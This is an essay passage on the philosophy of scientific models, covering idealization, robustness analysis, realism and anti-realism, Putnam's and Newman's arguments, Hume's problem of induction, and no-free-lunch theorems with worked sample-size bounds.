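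Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, recount how physicists once joked that people who studied the Ising model had caught "the Ising disease". Near the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears, a number called δ describes how steeply pressure varies with volume. In the 1960s, experiments suggested that δ was about 4.2. The older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2, only a little closer. Stronger evidence for the model came later, when better calculations and measurements moved towards each other. Physicists now understand that such a crude model works because the details of the molecules have almost no effect on δ near the critical point, and very different substances share the same value. Adding the real shape of a water molecule to the grid would make the model more realistic, but it wouldn't improve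 its value for δ.

### Justifying an idealization without reversing it

Several philosophers think McMullin's test is too demanding. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan objected in 2019 that scientists rarely begin with the full situation and simplify it, so they have no list of simplifications to reverse. Angela Potochnik described idealizations as rampant and unchecked in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She thinks scientists put little effort into removing them and often have no reason to.

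Luo and Chua agree that nobody can replace an idealization with the full truth, because nobody has it, but they argue that idealizations can still be checked. We only need to show that a model's answers are close to those of a more realistic description, which may itself be idealized. For example, we can check the ideal gas law against van der Waals's equation, which is more realistic but still treats molecules as featureless hard balls.

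Sometimes physicists can't relax a false assumption by adjusting a constant, but they can try to reach the same result without the assumption. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 model of what physicists now call a black hole is perfectly round and contains a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the singularity was a product of the perfect roundness. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities occur without any such symmetry, provided that gravity is strong enough somewhere to turn even outgoing light inwards. In 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed that such strong gravity can arise from less special starting conditions. By "singularity" Penrose and Hawking meant a path through space and time that comes to an end, rather than infinite curvature, but Luo and Chua consider the two notions close enough for this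 purpose.

They also accept a long record of measurement as a justification, if refining the model keeps reducing its errors. A first calculation from Newton's law gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns, and some astronomers began to doubt the law. In the eighteenth century Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation a step further and accounted for the rest, so the error had come from the approximation, not the law.

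A model's record can also count against it. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus in one of a fixed set of orbits. His model agreed to three figures with a constant that physicists had measured from hydrogen's light, and for some years refinements improved it. Then discrepancies appeared that no refinement removed, and physicists gave the model up. McMullin distrusted justifying a model by its record, because a model that physicists adjust until it fits may have nothing else in its favour. Luo and Chua reply that adjustment alone can hardly keep a model fitting new measurements of many kinds, year after year. That seems right, but such a record supports a model only under the conditions in which people have made measurements, and Bohr's model looked sound until physicists tried it under others.

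### Levins and the test of robustness

Ecologists can rarely make measurements like those of physicists, and they have to choose more carefully which falsehoods to accept. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that they can't maximize a model's generality, realism and precision at once. A faithful model of even a modest community of species might need hundreds of quantities, some of which would take a lifetime to measure, and nobody could solve its equations or understand the results. Fisheries biologists give up generality and model one stock of fish in detail. Others give up realism and use simple equations that apply to many species but describe none of them well. Levins preferred to give up precision and ask only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

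Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that this trade-off is not inevitable. The gas laws seem to support them, since van der Waals's equation is both more realistic and more general than the ideal law, which it includes as a special case. But it also requires measuring two more constants for every gas. Levins was concerned with the practical limits on what scientists can measure and understand, and measuring two constants takes much less work than measuring hundreds.

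If every manageable model is false, an ecologist needs to know whether a result comes from the part of the model that is right or from its simplifications. Levins proposed studying several models that share a central idea but make different false assumptions, to see whether they agree. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Box used the word "robust" for a related idea, a method whose answers hardly change when its assumptions are somewhat wrong.

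A model of predators and prey, which Vito Volterra published in 1926, shows how the test works. It has N prey and P predators:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP.

Prey multiply at a rate r, predators die at a rate m, a measures how often predators catch prey, and each prey eaten adds e new predators. The populations balance when the number of prey is m/(ea) and the number of predators is r/a. If r is 1 per year, m is 0.5, a is 0.01 and e is 0.1, there are 500 prey and 100 predators. Suppose a farmer then sprays an insecticide that kills both at a rate of 0.2 per year, so r falls to 0.8 and m rises to 0.7. The new balance is 700 prey and 80 predators. The number of prey rises even though the insecticide kills them, because their number at balance depends on how fast the predators die, m, but not on r.

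The model falsely assumes, among other things, that prey left alone would multiply without limit. If their food can support only 2,000 of them, the balance is 500 prey and 75 predators before spraying, and 700 prey and 45 predators afterwards, so the prey still gain. In Volterra's original model, populations that start out of balance rise and fall in cycles for ever, but with limited food the cycles die away. The endless cycles therefore depend on the false assumption, while the effect of spraying does not. In the 1940s, Californian citrus growers who sprayed DDT killed the beetles that had been eating a scale insect, and the scale insect returned in force.

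Orzack and Sober criticized this test too. If all the models are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. Both versions of Volterra's model assume that the spray kills predators as well as prey, and if it killed only prey, the number of prey would stay at 500 in both. Weisberg replies in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that the test supports a conditional claim: if predators and prey affect each other in this way, a poison that kills both will favour the prey. Ecologists have to observe a particular orchard to find out whether it meets the condition. Robustness analysis therefore establishes less than Levins's phrase suggests, but it is still useful, since an ecologist who used it would have had reason not to expect endless cycles.

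### Do falsehoods explain anything?

A false model can predict correctly, but many philosophers have held that it can't explain. Carl Hempel required the statements in a scientific explanation to be true. Nancy Cartwright, in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), concluded that the fundamental laws of physics explain a great deal but are true only of the objects in a model, not of real things. For example, the law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but the total force is different if the masses also carry electric charge.

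Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), tries to keep truth as a condition of explanation. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The usual explanation is that molecules in half the space hit the walls twice as often. This assumes that the molecules never hit one another, although they do so constantly. Strevens answers that these collisions make no difference to the law, and that the false assumption is a way of conveying this. Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* uses the same example to argue that an explanation of a quantity's approximate value is better if it leaves out influences that affect only the exact value.

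Catherine Elgin denies that the falsehood is only a way of stating a truth. In *True Enough* (2017) she argues that an ideal gas improves our understanding because it exemplifies features that real gases share, as a paint swatch exemplifies a colour, and makes them easier to see. Potochnik holds that science aims at understanding, and that false models often provide it better than accurate ones because they make a pattern of causes easier to grasp. Strevens could accept most of this as an account of why people find such models helpful. The disagreement is over models that are also false about things that make a difference to what is being explained.

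Collin Rice argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that some models distort their targets so thoroughly that no one can separate their harmless falsehoods from an accurate core. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, likewise calls it a "half-measure" to accept only harmless idealizations as explanatory.

Alisa Bokulich's example is Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron orbits the nucleus. According to quantum mechanics, the electron has no orbit. Yet the model correctly gives its possible energies as −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron falling from the third level to the second should release 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does emit this light. Bokulich argues that the model explains hydrogen's spectrum because it correctly shows how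 the spectrum would differ under other conditions. For example, if the nucleus had twice the charge, the energies would be four times as large, as they are in a helium atom that has lost one electron.

Strevens's treatment of Boyle's law doesn't work here. A teacher can replace "molecules never collide" with "collisions make no difference" and keep the whole explanation, but nothing can replace the orbits in the same way, because Bohr's calculation is about them. Someone who holds that explanations must be true therefore has to say that Bohr's model predicts the red line and quantum mechanics explains it. Bokulich's view fits the way physicists use the model, but the model's reliability has limits that can't be found from the model alone. For example, Bohr's electron circles the nucleus in its lowest state and so has angular momentum, whereas the real electron's orbital angular momentum in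 that state is zero.

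## Can a model be checked if no one sees the world without one?

Physicists found the limits of Bohr's model by comparing its predictions with measurements. But a measurement is also a representation. A recorded wavelength stands for a property of the light, and the physicist who recorded it relied on a model of how the instrument works. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson concluded that nobody ever has direct access to the world.

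Bateson (1970), in *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture in Korzybski's memory, argued that what gets from the territory onto a map is differences, such as those in height, vegetation or population. A map of perfectly uniform country would show only its edges. Bateson then asked what the territory is. Somebody went out "with a retina or a measuring stick" and put the results on paper, so the paper map represents an image in the surveyor's eye, which is itself a representation, and so on without end. "The territory never gets in at all," he said, and the mental world is only "maps of maps of maps".

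The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, from whom Bateson borrowed the phrase *Ding an sich*, or thing in itself. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that space, time and causation are forms in which the human mind arranges experience, so we know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. He also argued that nobody can check a belief by comparing it with its object. In *What is Physics For?*, Frank, Pienaar and colleagues (2026) quote his reasoning that the object is outside us and our cognition of it is within us, so we can only compare one cognition with another. They agree, and think quantum mechanics has made the point harder to ignore, because on their reading an electron has no definite wave-like or particle-like properties until somebody measures it. Other physicists interpret the theory as describing a world that doesn't depend on observers.

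None of these writers thinks that science is an illusion. Kant took Newton's physics to be genuine knowledge of the world as it appears.

### Predictions that fail

That we know the world only through representations doesn't imply that we cannot know it, unless representations carry over nothing from what they represent. Bateson's own lecture suggests that they do carry something over. He remarked in a footnote that at every step the earlier state is a territory and the later one a map of it. Suppose the sea warms by a degree. The mercury in a ship's thermometer rises, an officer writes down a higher number, and a line on a chart ashore goes up. A difference in the sea has made a difference to the chart, which fits Bateson's definition of information as "a difference which makes a difference".

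Kant's point about comparison is harder to answer, since an officer who doubts the thermometer can only check it against another instrument. But comparing two representations can still be informative if the people who made one had no control over the other.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that they and most physicists thought carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves back and forth at right angles, and recombined them to make a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the ether was streaming past the laboratory, the pattern should have shifted by 0.4 of the width of a band as they turned the apparatus. The shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that. They had relied on models at every stage, including the wave theory of light and a theory of their instrument, and those models led them to expect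 the larger shift. If their minds had supplied everything they observed, it is hard to see why they didn't observe the shift they expected.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment always tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. When experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and supposed that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion through it. Einstein later did without the ether.

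A follower of Kant can accept all of this. Kant believed that something outside us affects our senses, but that we can't know what it is like apart from any human way of knowing it. The Australian philosopher David Stove ridiculed the argument that because we can know things only as we know them, we can't know them as they are in themselves. By the same reasoning, he said, nobody can eat oysters as they are in themselves, since we can eat them only under the conditions for eating. This is a fair reply to Bateson, whose case rests only on the fact that there is always an intermediary. It doesn't answer Kant's further arguments, such as his argument that space and time come from us.

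### Knowing only the structure

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can't know what unperceived things are like in themselves, but we can infer their structure, because different perceptions must have different causes. The mathematician Max Newman compared this knowledge to what a blind person can learn about a picture. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he showed that if we know only the structure of things, we know almost nothing about them.

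Suppose a table holds a spoon, a candle and a key, and somebody in the next room learns only that they have the structure of a queue. This means that there is some relation which the first object has to the second and the third, which the second has to the third, and which holds in no other case. "Heavier than" might be such a relation, but the report doesn't mention weight. In the logic Russell used, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. The set

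{(spoon, candle), (spoon, key), (candle, key)}

therefore makes the report true, whatever the objects weigh and wherever they lie. Someone else could report that the objects form a ring, in which the first has some relation to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. That is true as well, because of the set

{(spoon, candle), (candle, key), (key, spoon)}.

These three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair. That makes 2⁹, or 512, relations, which include every pattern three objects can form. So either report can be false only if the table holds the wrong number of things.

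A report that "heavier than" arranges the objects in a queue, however, would be false if the spoon and the candle weighed the same. Bell's list, which matched numbers to men, was likewise informative because its users knew that the relation was "older than".

Newman answered the objection that a relation made up by listing pairs is not a real one by arguing that real relations are just as easy to find. If we label the key a, and the spoon and candle α and β, then "has a label from a different alphabet" connects the key with each of the others, but doesn't connect the spoon and candle with each other. This relation is silly, but it isn't defined by listing pairs. To exclude it, Russell would have to say that some relations are important and others trivial. Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations if all we know is which things they connect. Importance would then have to be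 one of the basic qualities of the world, which he thought absurd.

Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, prints Russell's reply to Newman of 24 April 1928. Russell admitted that his claim to know nothing but structure was "either false or trivial", and was "somewhat ashamed" of having missed the point. He had been assuming that a relation we can perceive, a kind of overlap in space and time, also connects the things we perceive with things we don't. Newman had suggested much the same solution, but warned that anyone who claims to know one such relation directly has to explain why we couldn't know other things about the unperceived world in the same way.

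### Putnam's reshuffled words

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, raised a similar problem for all of language. Logicians use "model" in nearly the reverse of its scientific sense. They start with a theory, and a model of it is any collection of objects, together with an assignment of the theory's words to those objects, that makes the theory's sentences true. "Interpretation" is a less confusing name for this.

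Suppose the world contains only a cat, Tib, and a dog, Rex, and that a theory consists of three sentences: Tib is a cat, Rex is a dog, and Rex chases Tib. The usual interpretation makes all three true, and so does this one:

| Word | Usual interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tib" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "is a cat" | is a cat | is a dog |
| "is a dog" | is a dog | is a cat |
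| "chases" | chases | is chased by |

"Rex chases Tib" now means that the cat is chased by the dog, which is true. The same method works for any number of objects. However we reshuffle them, each sentence stays true or false as before if we adjust every word to match.

Putnam applied this to an ideal scientific theory, one that is consistent and agrees with every possible observation. Kurt Gödel had proved that every consistent theory in standard first-order logic has some interpretation that makes it true. Putnam showed that, in such an interpretation, words for observable things can still apply to the things they usually do. A realist holds that even an ideal theory might be false, and so must say that this interpretation might not be the right one. But if only observation and theory can pick out the right interpretation, one that makes the theory true is as good a candidate as any other.

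Putnam rejected the reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. He called this "just adding more theory", because the word "cause" also needs an interpretation, and someone can reshuffle that interpretation too. He thought philosophers had created the problem by imagining a language that people fully know how to use but that still lacks an interpretation, so he didn't conclude that nobody knows what "cat" refers to. In his view, understanding a language is knowing how to verify its sentences, and the idea of an ideal but false theory makes no sense.

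Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found this incredible and looked for the mistake. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the other words in the description already refer to things. But nobody can introduce every word at once this way, because then any world could make any theory true, unless the theory was inconsistent or the world had too few things in it. Lewis credited Newman with anticipating the argument, and concluded that something besides our theories must help to fix what our words refer to.

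He then answered the charge that any such constraint is just more theory. If causation helps to fix reference, the right interpretation has to connect "cat" with the animals that actually cause its use, not just make some sentences about causation come out true. Similarly, a tethered goat stays where it is because of the rope, not because of anyone's theory of ropes.

Lewis himself preferred a constraint that comes from the things referred to. Some classes, such as the silver things, group objects that are alike in nature, while others are arbitrary. Objects can be arbitrary too, and his example is one made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The less arbitrary something is, the more eligible it is to be what a word refers to, and the best interpretation balances eligible referents against making what we say true. Fundamental physical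 properties such as mass and charge are the most eligible. Cats are less eligible, but a definition of "cat" in terms of those properties would still be far shorter than a definition of an arbitrary jumble. Under this constraint a theory can be false, because there may be no interpretation with eligible referents that makes it true. The constraint also deals with the objects on the table, since "heavier than" is more eligible than "has a label from a different alphabet".

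This is very close to what Newman called absurd. Putnam, as Lewis reports, called it "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover just such special properties, and that denying them means doubting part of physics. That is a good answer to someone who already accepts physics at face value, but the argument was partly about whether to do so. Williams (2007) considers eligibility the best defence available to views like Lewis's, but describes conditions under which it gives words the wrong referents.

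Lewis's remarks on why sceptics about reference seem unbeatable also apply to Bateson. Whatever account of reference someone gives, the sceptic can ask what fixes the reference of the words in it. No answer will satisfy the sceptic, but the account may still be correct. Likewise, any check on a map can be redescribed as another map. Someone who demands a check without representations will therefore never be satisfied, but that does not show that the checks fail.

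### The bright spot and the ether

Scientific realists claim more than that the world can upset our predictions, since such a world might still be very unlike our theories. In *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave describes realism as the view that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* adds that this includes knowledge of unobservable things.

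The main argument for realism is the success of science, above all in predicting things that nobody expected. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition of the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who thought light consisted of particles, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, and he thought this absurd result refuted it. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Realists say it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a theory that was badly wrong about light had got this right. Putnam had given the argument its best-known form some years before *Models and Reality*, when he called realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine).

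But Fresnel thought his waves were vibrations in the ether, and there is no ether. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were successful in their time but that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours in medicine, phlogiston, the heat fluid called caloric, and the ether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls the resulting argument the pessimistic induction. It holds that if successful theories have so often turned out false, we should expect ours to be false too.

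Stathis Psillos and other realists reply that most of the theories on the list weren't successful enough to count. The theory of humours, for example, never predicted anything as surprising as Poisson's spot. They argue that when a rejected theory did make such a prediction, the parts that produced it have usually survived.

Peter Lewis gave another reply, a statistical one, in 2001. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 past theories were true and all of these succeeded, while a tenth of the 900 false ones succeeded too. A historian could then list 90 successful but false theories, although most of the successful ones, 100 out of 190, were true. We can't infer from a list like Laudan's how likely a successful theory is to be true without some idea of these proportions. The no-miracles argument has the same gap. If only 10 of the 1,000 theories were true and a tenth of the 990 others succeeded, 99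 of the 109 successful theories would be false, even though any one false theory would be unlikely to succeed. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender concluded in 2004 that neither argument can settle the matter for science as a whole, and that it is better to argue about particular theories. This seems right, and it makes the case of the ether more interesting than the length of Laudan's list.

### Keeping the equations

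John Worrall proposed in 1989 that realists should believe what a theory implies about structure and suspend judgment on the things that have that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes this as an attempt to have "the best of both worlds" by explaining the success of theories without ignoring the history of rejected ones.

His main example is a set of equations that Fresnel derived for light striking a surface such as glass. If light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle r, the height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

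sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

for light that vibrates parallel to the surface, and

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

for light that vibrates at right angles to this. The brightness is the square of the height. For ordinary glass and an angle of 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, so the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the first kind of light and less than 1 per cent of the second. Fresnel thought that particles of ether were vibrating. Maxwell's theory, which replaced his, has changing electric and magnetic fields instead, but it gives the same equations and so the same percentages. According to Worrall, Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light and right about its structure, which is why he succeeded.

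*Is Structure Not Enough* explains that Newman's objection applies here too. If the structural realist claims only that some relations among unobservable things fit the equations, this follows almost entirely from there being enough things. Worrall's defenders can answer that Fresnel's equations are about particular quantities, including angles and intensities that anyone can measure. This answers the objection for the measurable quantities, but for the unobserved ones they seem to need something like Lewis's eligible relations, or a directly known relation like Russell's. But someone who knows that light involves an oscillating quantity whose square gives the brightness already knows something about its nature, so the line between structure and nature becomes hard to draw. Fresnel's example is also unusually neat, since an old equation more often survives only as an approximation to a new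 one, as Newton's law of gravitation does in Einstein's theory.

Kyle Stanford objected to this and similar attempts to save the good parts of old theories, because we can pick out those parts only afterwards. Before Maxwell, for example, physicists could hardly imagine waves without a medium to carry them. Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have already thought of the true theory. History suggests that often they hadn't. In 1868 Darwin, trying to explain how a parent's body shapes the child's, proposed that every part of the parent's body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material, although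 this would have explained much of his evidence.

The most promising reply is that scientists can sometimes rule out alternatives without thinking of each one. Michelson and Morley found no shift in their experiment, which counted against every theory that implied one, including theories nobody had written down. Realists also point out that there are many more scientists today, looking much harder. Stanford replied that competition for grants and review by established colleagues may make them less adventurous than Darwin's generation. He doesn't doubt everything, however. His argument is strongest for theories about remote or fundamental matters, and weakest where the evidence doesn't work by eliminating alternatives.

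### Stopping at what people can observe

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that everything they imply about observable things and events is true. Science doesn't also need to aim at truth about unobservable things. A physicist can use the theory of electrons to design experiments while remaining undecided about whether electrons exist. In this view, which van Fraassen called constructive empiricism, the theory's claims about electrons keep their literal meaning and may be true.

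He had a Darwinian answer to the no-miracles argument. A mouse that runs from cats doesn't need true beliefs about them, since mice that didn't run have left no descendants. Similarly, scientists have thrown out the theories that failed, so it is no miracle that the ones they kept succeed. But this explains only why scientists hold successful theories, not why any one of those theories succeeds. If a shop sells only clocks that kept good time last week, its stock will be accurate, but we have to look at a clock's mechanism to explain why it keeps time.

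Van Fraassen's position also depends on where observation ends. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable, because an astronaut could see them with the naked eye, but not things that people can see only with a microscope. Ian Hacking replied with the example of blood platelets. An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in them, and a fluorescence microscope, which works by an entirely different physical process, shows the same arrangement. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if both instruments produced the same pattern and nothing in the platelet corresponded to it.

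Van Fraassen can consistently say that the agreement between the images is itself an observable fact, which an adequate theory must predict, and that nobody has to believe anything further. But we also trust a thermometer, or think that a table we can see and touch is really there, because independent methods agree. A constructive empiricist relies on that reasoning for things the size of tables and needs a reason other than the limits of human eyesight to give it up for smaller ones. Van Fraassen's reason is caution, because a belief about unobservable things adds another way of being wrong, and no future observation can expose the error unless it also counts against the theory's empirical adequacy.

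### Two models of the nucleus

Scientists sometimes rely on models that look incompatible. In the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, protons and neutrons jostle their neighbours like molecules in a drop of water. This model gives good estimates of how much energy holds nuclei together and helps explain how a large nucleus splits. In the shell model, each particle moves almost freely in its own orbit, which explains why nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are especially stable.

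In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Michela Massimi accepts that all scientific knowledge comes from some historical and cultural perspective, with its own instruments, concepts and standards of evidence, and that nobody can step outside every perspective. But she is a realist about phenomena, which she thinks scientists establish by reasoning from different perspectives and criticizing one another's results. She sees a model more as a tool for finding out what is possible than as a picture of a hidden object. So on her view, physicists can use both the liquid drop model and the shell model of the nucleus without believing that it is literally a drop and literally a set of orbits.

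Anjan Chakravartty has argued that views of this kind collapse into ordinary realism. If each model is right about how a nucleus behaves under certain conditions, then these are facts about the nucleus and not perspectival. If the models really contradict each other, they can't both be true. Nuclear physics gives this criticism some support, because physicists can partly explain why both models work. In quantum mechanics, two neutrons can't be in the same state, and neither can two protons. Most of the states a collision could knock them into are already full, so few collisions happen and each particle moves almost as if it were alone, even though the nucleus is as densely packed as a drop. An ordinary realist will say that this describes the nucleus and shows what each of the simpler models left out. Massimi can reply that the explanation also comes from a perspective, that of quantum physics,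 and may still be true.

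## How can a limited sample support a model of cases not yet seen?

Physicists use the liquid-drop model to estimate the binding energy of nuclei that nobody has measured, using evidence from other nuclei. We use most useful models to draw conclusions beyond our evidence in this way, and in 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies doing so.

His best-known example, from a later book, is our expectation that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because bread has done so in the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, Hume considered two kinds of argument for this expectation. A demonstrative argument would have to show that the opposite is contradictory, but we can imagine without contradiction a loaf that looks like ordinary bread and is poisonous. An argument from experience would infer that the future will resemble the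 past because it has done so until now, which assumes what it is meant to prove. Hume thought that we form the expectation by habit, and he wanted to know what reasoning could support it, without asking us to give it up.

### Green and grue

Even someone who is sure that the future will resemble the past doesn't yet know what to expect. Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence fits both patterns equally well, but if we extend the first, we expect an emerald dug up after the date to be green, and if we extend the second, we expect it to be blue.

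We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a colour word does so depends on the words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that we should extend the patterns whose names people have often used for this purpose in the past, as they have used "green". This describes our practice well, but it can't answer Hume because it relies on past practice as a guide. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats Hume's and Goodman's arguments as one regress. Induction doesn't justify the assumption that the future will resemble the past, or the choice of respects in which it will.

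### Counting the possibilities

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave this idea a mathematical form, which computer scientists call a no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with the problem of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three features: whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. These features give eight kinds of bowl. Suppose that the kind determines the taste, and that the eater has tried five kinds and found them all bad. The three untried kinds could be good or bad in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. One rule extends the pattern by predicting that all three will be bad, and a contrary rule predicts that all three will be good.

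| What the three untried kinds are really like | Errors of "all bad" | Errors of "all good" |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad, bad | 0 | 3 |
| bad, bad, good | 1 | 2 |
| bad, good, bad | 1 | 2 |
| good, bad, bad | 1 | 2 |
| bad, good, good | 2 | 1 |
| good, bad, good | 2 | 1 |
| good, good, bad | 2 | 1 |
| good, good, good | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other rule also averages 1.5 errors. Whatever a rule predicts for an untried kind, it is right in four of the eight rows and wrong in the other four, so it averages half an error on each of the three kinds.

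Wolpert proved this for any number of inputs and any method of learning from data, even when the labels depend partly on chance. The theorem covers only errors on unseen cases, and it gives every possible labelling equal weight. Cross-validation, a common way to choose between methods, holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts that part best. On Wolpert's average, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts that part worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the result to two scientists who choose between hypotheses in different ways, and concludes that we have no reason, prior to experience, to prefer one scientist's choice to the other's.

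The result also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose an unseen number is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, and the penalty is the square of the error. The average penalty is then 10 for guessing 5 and 35 for guessing 0. Wolpert discussed such exceptions in a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. But guessing 5 is the safer choice even before anyone has seen data, so the exception doesn't show that anything can be learned from a sample.

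### What an assumption buys

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the same data. The simplest kind is a limit on the learner's hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses it can consider.

Suppose the eater considers only rules on which the taste depends on at most one feature. There are eight of these: always good, always bad, and two for each feature. Any two of them disagree about at least four of the eight kinds of bowl, so no two can agree about five. After five bad bowls of different kinds, only "always bad" is left, so the three untried kinds must be bad too. Without this limit, the eater would have started with 256 rules and would still have eight, one for each row of the table. But the conclusion depends on the assumption. If only hot, bright, reeking oatmeal is good, an eater who makes the assumption and hasn't tried that kind will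 confidently predict that it is bad.

The same idea gives a general formula for how much data is enough. Suppose a learner has a finite class of |H| hypotheses, one of which is true. It receives n examples drawn independently and at random from a fixed source, which will also supply the new cases. The learner keeps any hypothesis that fits all n examples. The goal is for that hypothesis to have an error of at most ε, where the error is the probability that it is wrong about a new case.

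The danger is that a hypothesis with a larger error fits the sample by luck. Such a hypothesis gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). At most |H| hypotheses are bad in this way. The chance that at least one of them survives can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is below |H|e^(−εn). To keep it to at most δ, the learner needs

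n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (6.91 + 3.00)/0.05, or just over 198, so 199 examples are enough. The bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, so 337 examples are enough for a million hypotheses.

Without any bias, the formula is useless. Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million kinds of case, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules for labelling them. For this class of rules, the formula gives a sample size of about 14.5 million examples, or roughly fourteen for every kind of case, which would leave little to predict.

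The calculation assumes that the class contains the truth only to ensure that at least one hypothesis will fit the sample. If the truth lies outside the class, a bad hypothesis is no more likely to fit, but the class may contain no hypothesis that does.

Wolpert warned against reading too much into guarantees like this one. The formula gives the chance that a bad hypothesis will fit the sample, not the chance that a hypothesis that fits is bad. It therefore doesn't imply that if a hypothesis from a small class fits a large sample, its error on unseen cases is probably small. In a world where every labelling is equally likely and there are a great many kinds of case, 1,000 rules chosen in advance will all be wrong about half the time. The chance that any of them fits 199 examples is around 1 in 10⁵⁷, but a rule that did fit would still be wrong about half the unseen cases. The no-miracles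 argument for scientific realism has the same gap, since it also needs some idea of how common true theories were to begin with.

### Samples from somewhere else

The formula assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, which is close to the principle that Hume said nobody could prove.

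If the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, however large the sample. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received about 2.4 million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57 per cent of the vote. Roosevelt won with about 61 per cent. The magazine had taken its addresses largely from lists of car owners and telephone subscribers, and most of the people it wrote to never replied.

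A sample can also be fair when it is drawn and later go out of date. Suppose that one bowl of oatmeal in 500 is cold, and that the eater's rule is right about hot bowls and wrong about cold ones. A sample of 199 bowls has about two chances in three of containing no cold bowl. The rule then fits every example, and its error over all bowls is only 0.2 per cent, well below the limit of 5 per cent. If the stove breaks and half the bowls arrive cold, the same rule will be wrong half the time.

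When a population already exists, such as this year's voters, researchers can sample it at random so that the sampled and unseen cases come from the same source. They cannot yet sample next year's voters, so a forecast needs some further reason to think that the source will stay the same.

### A line, a parabola and a quartic

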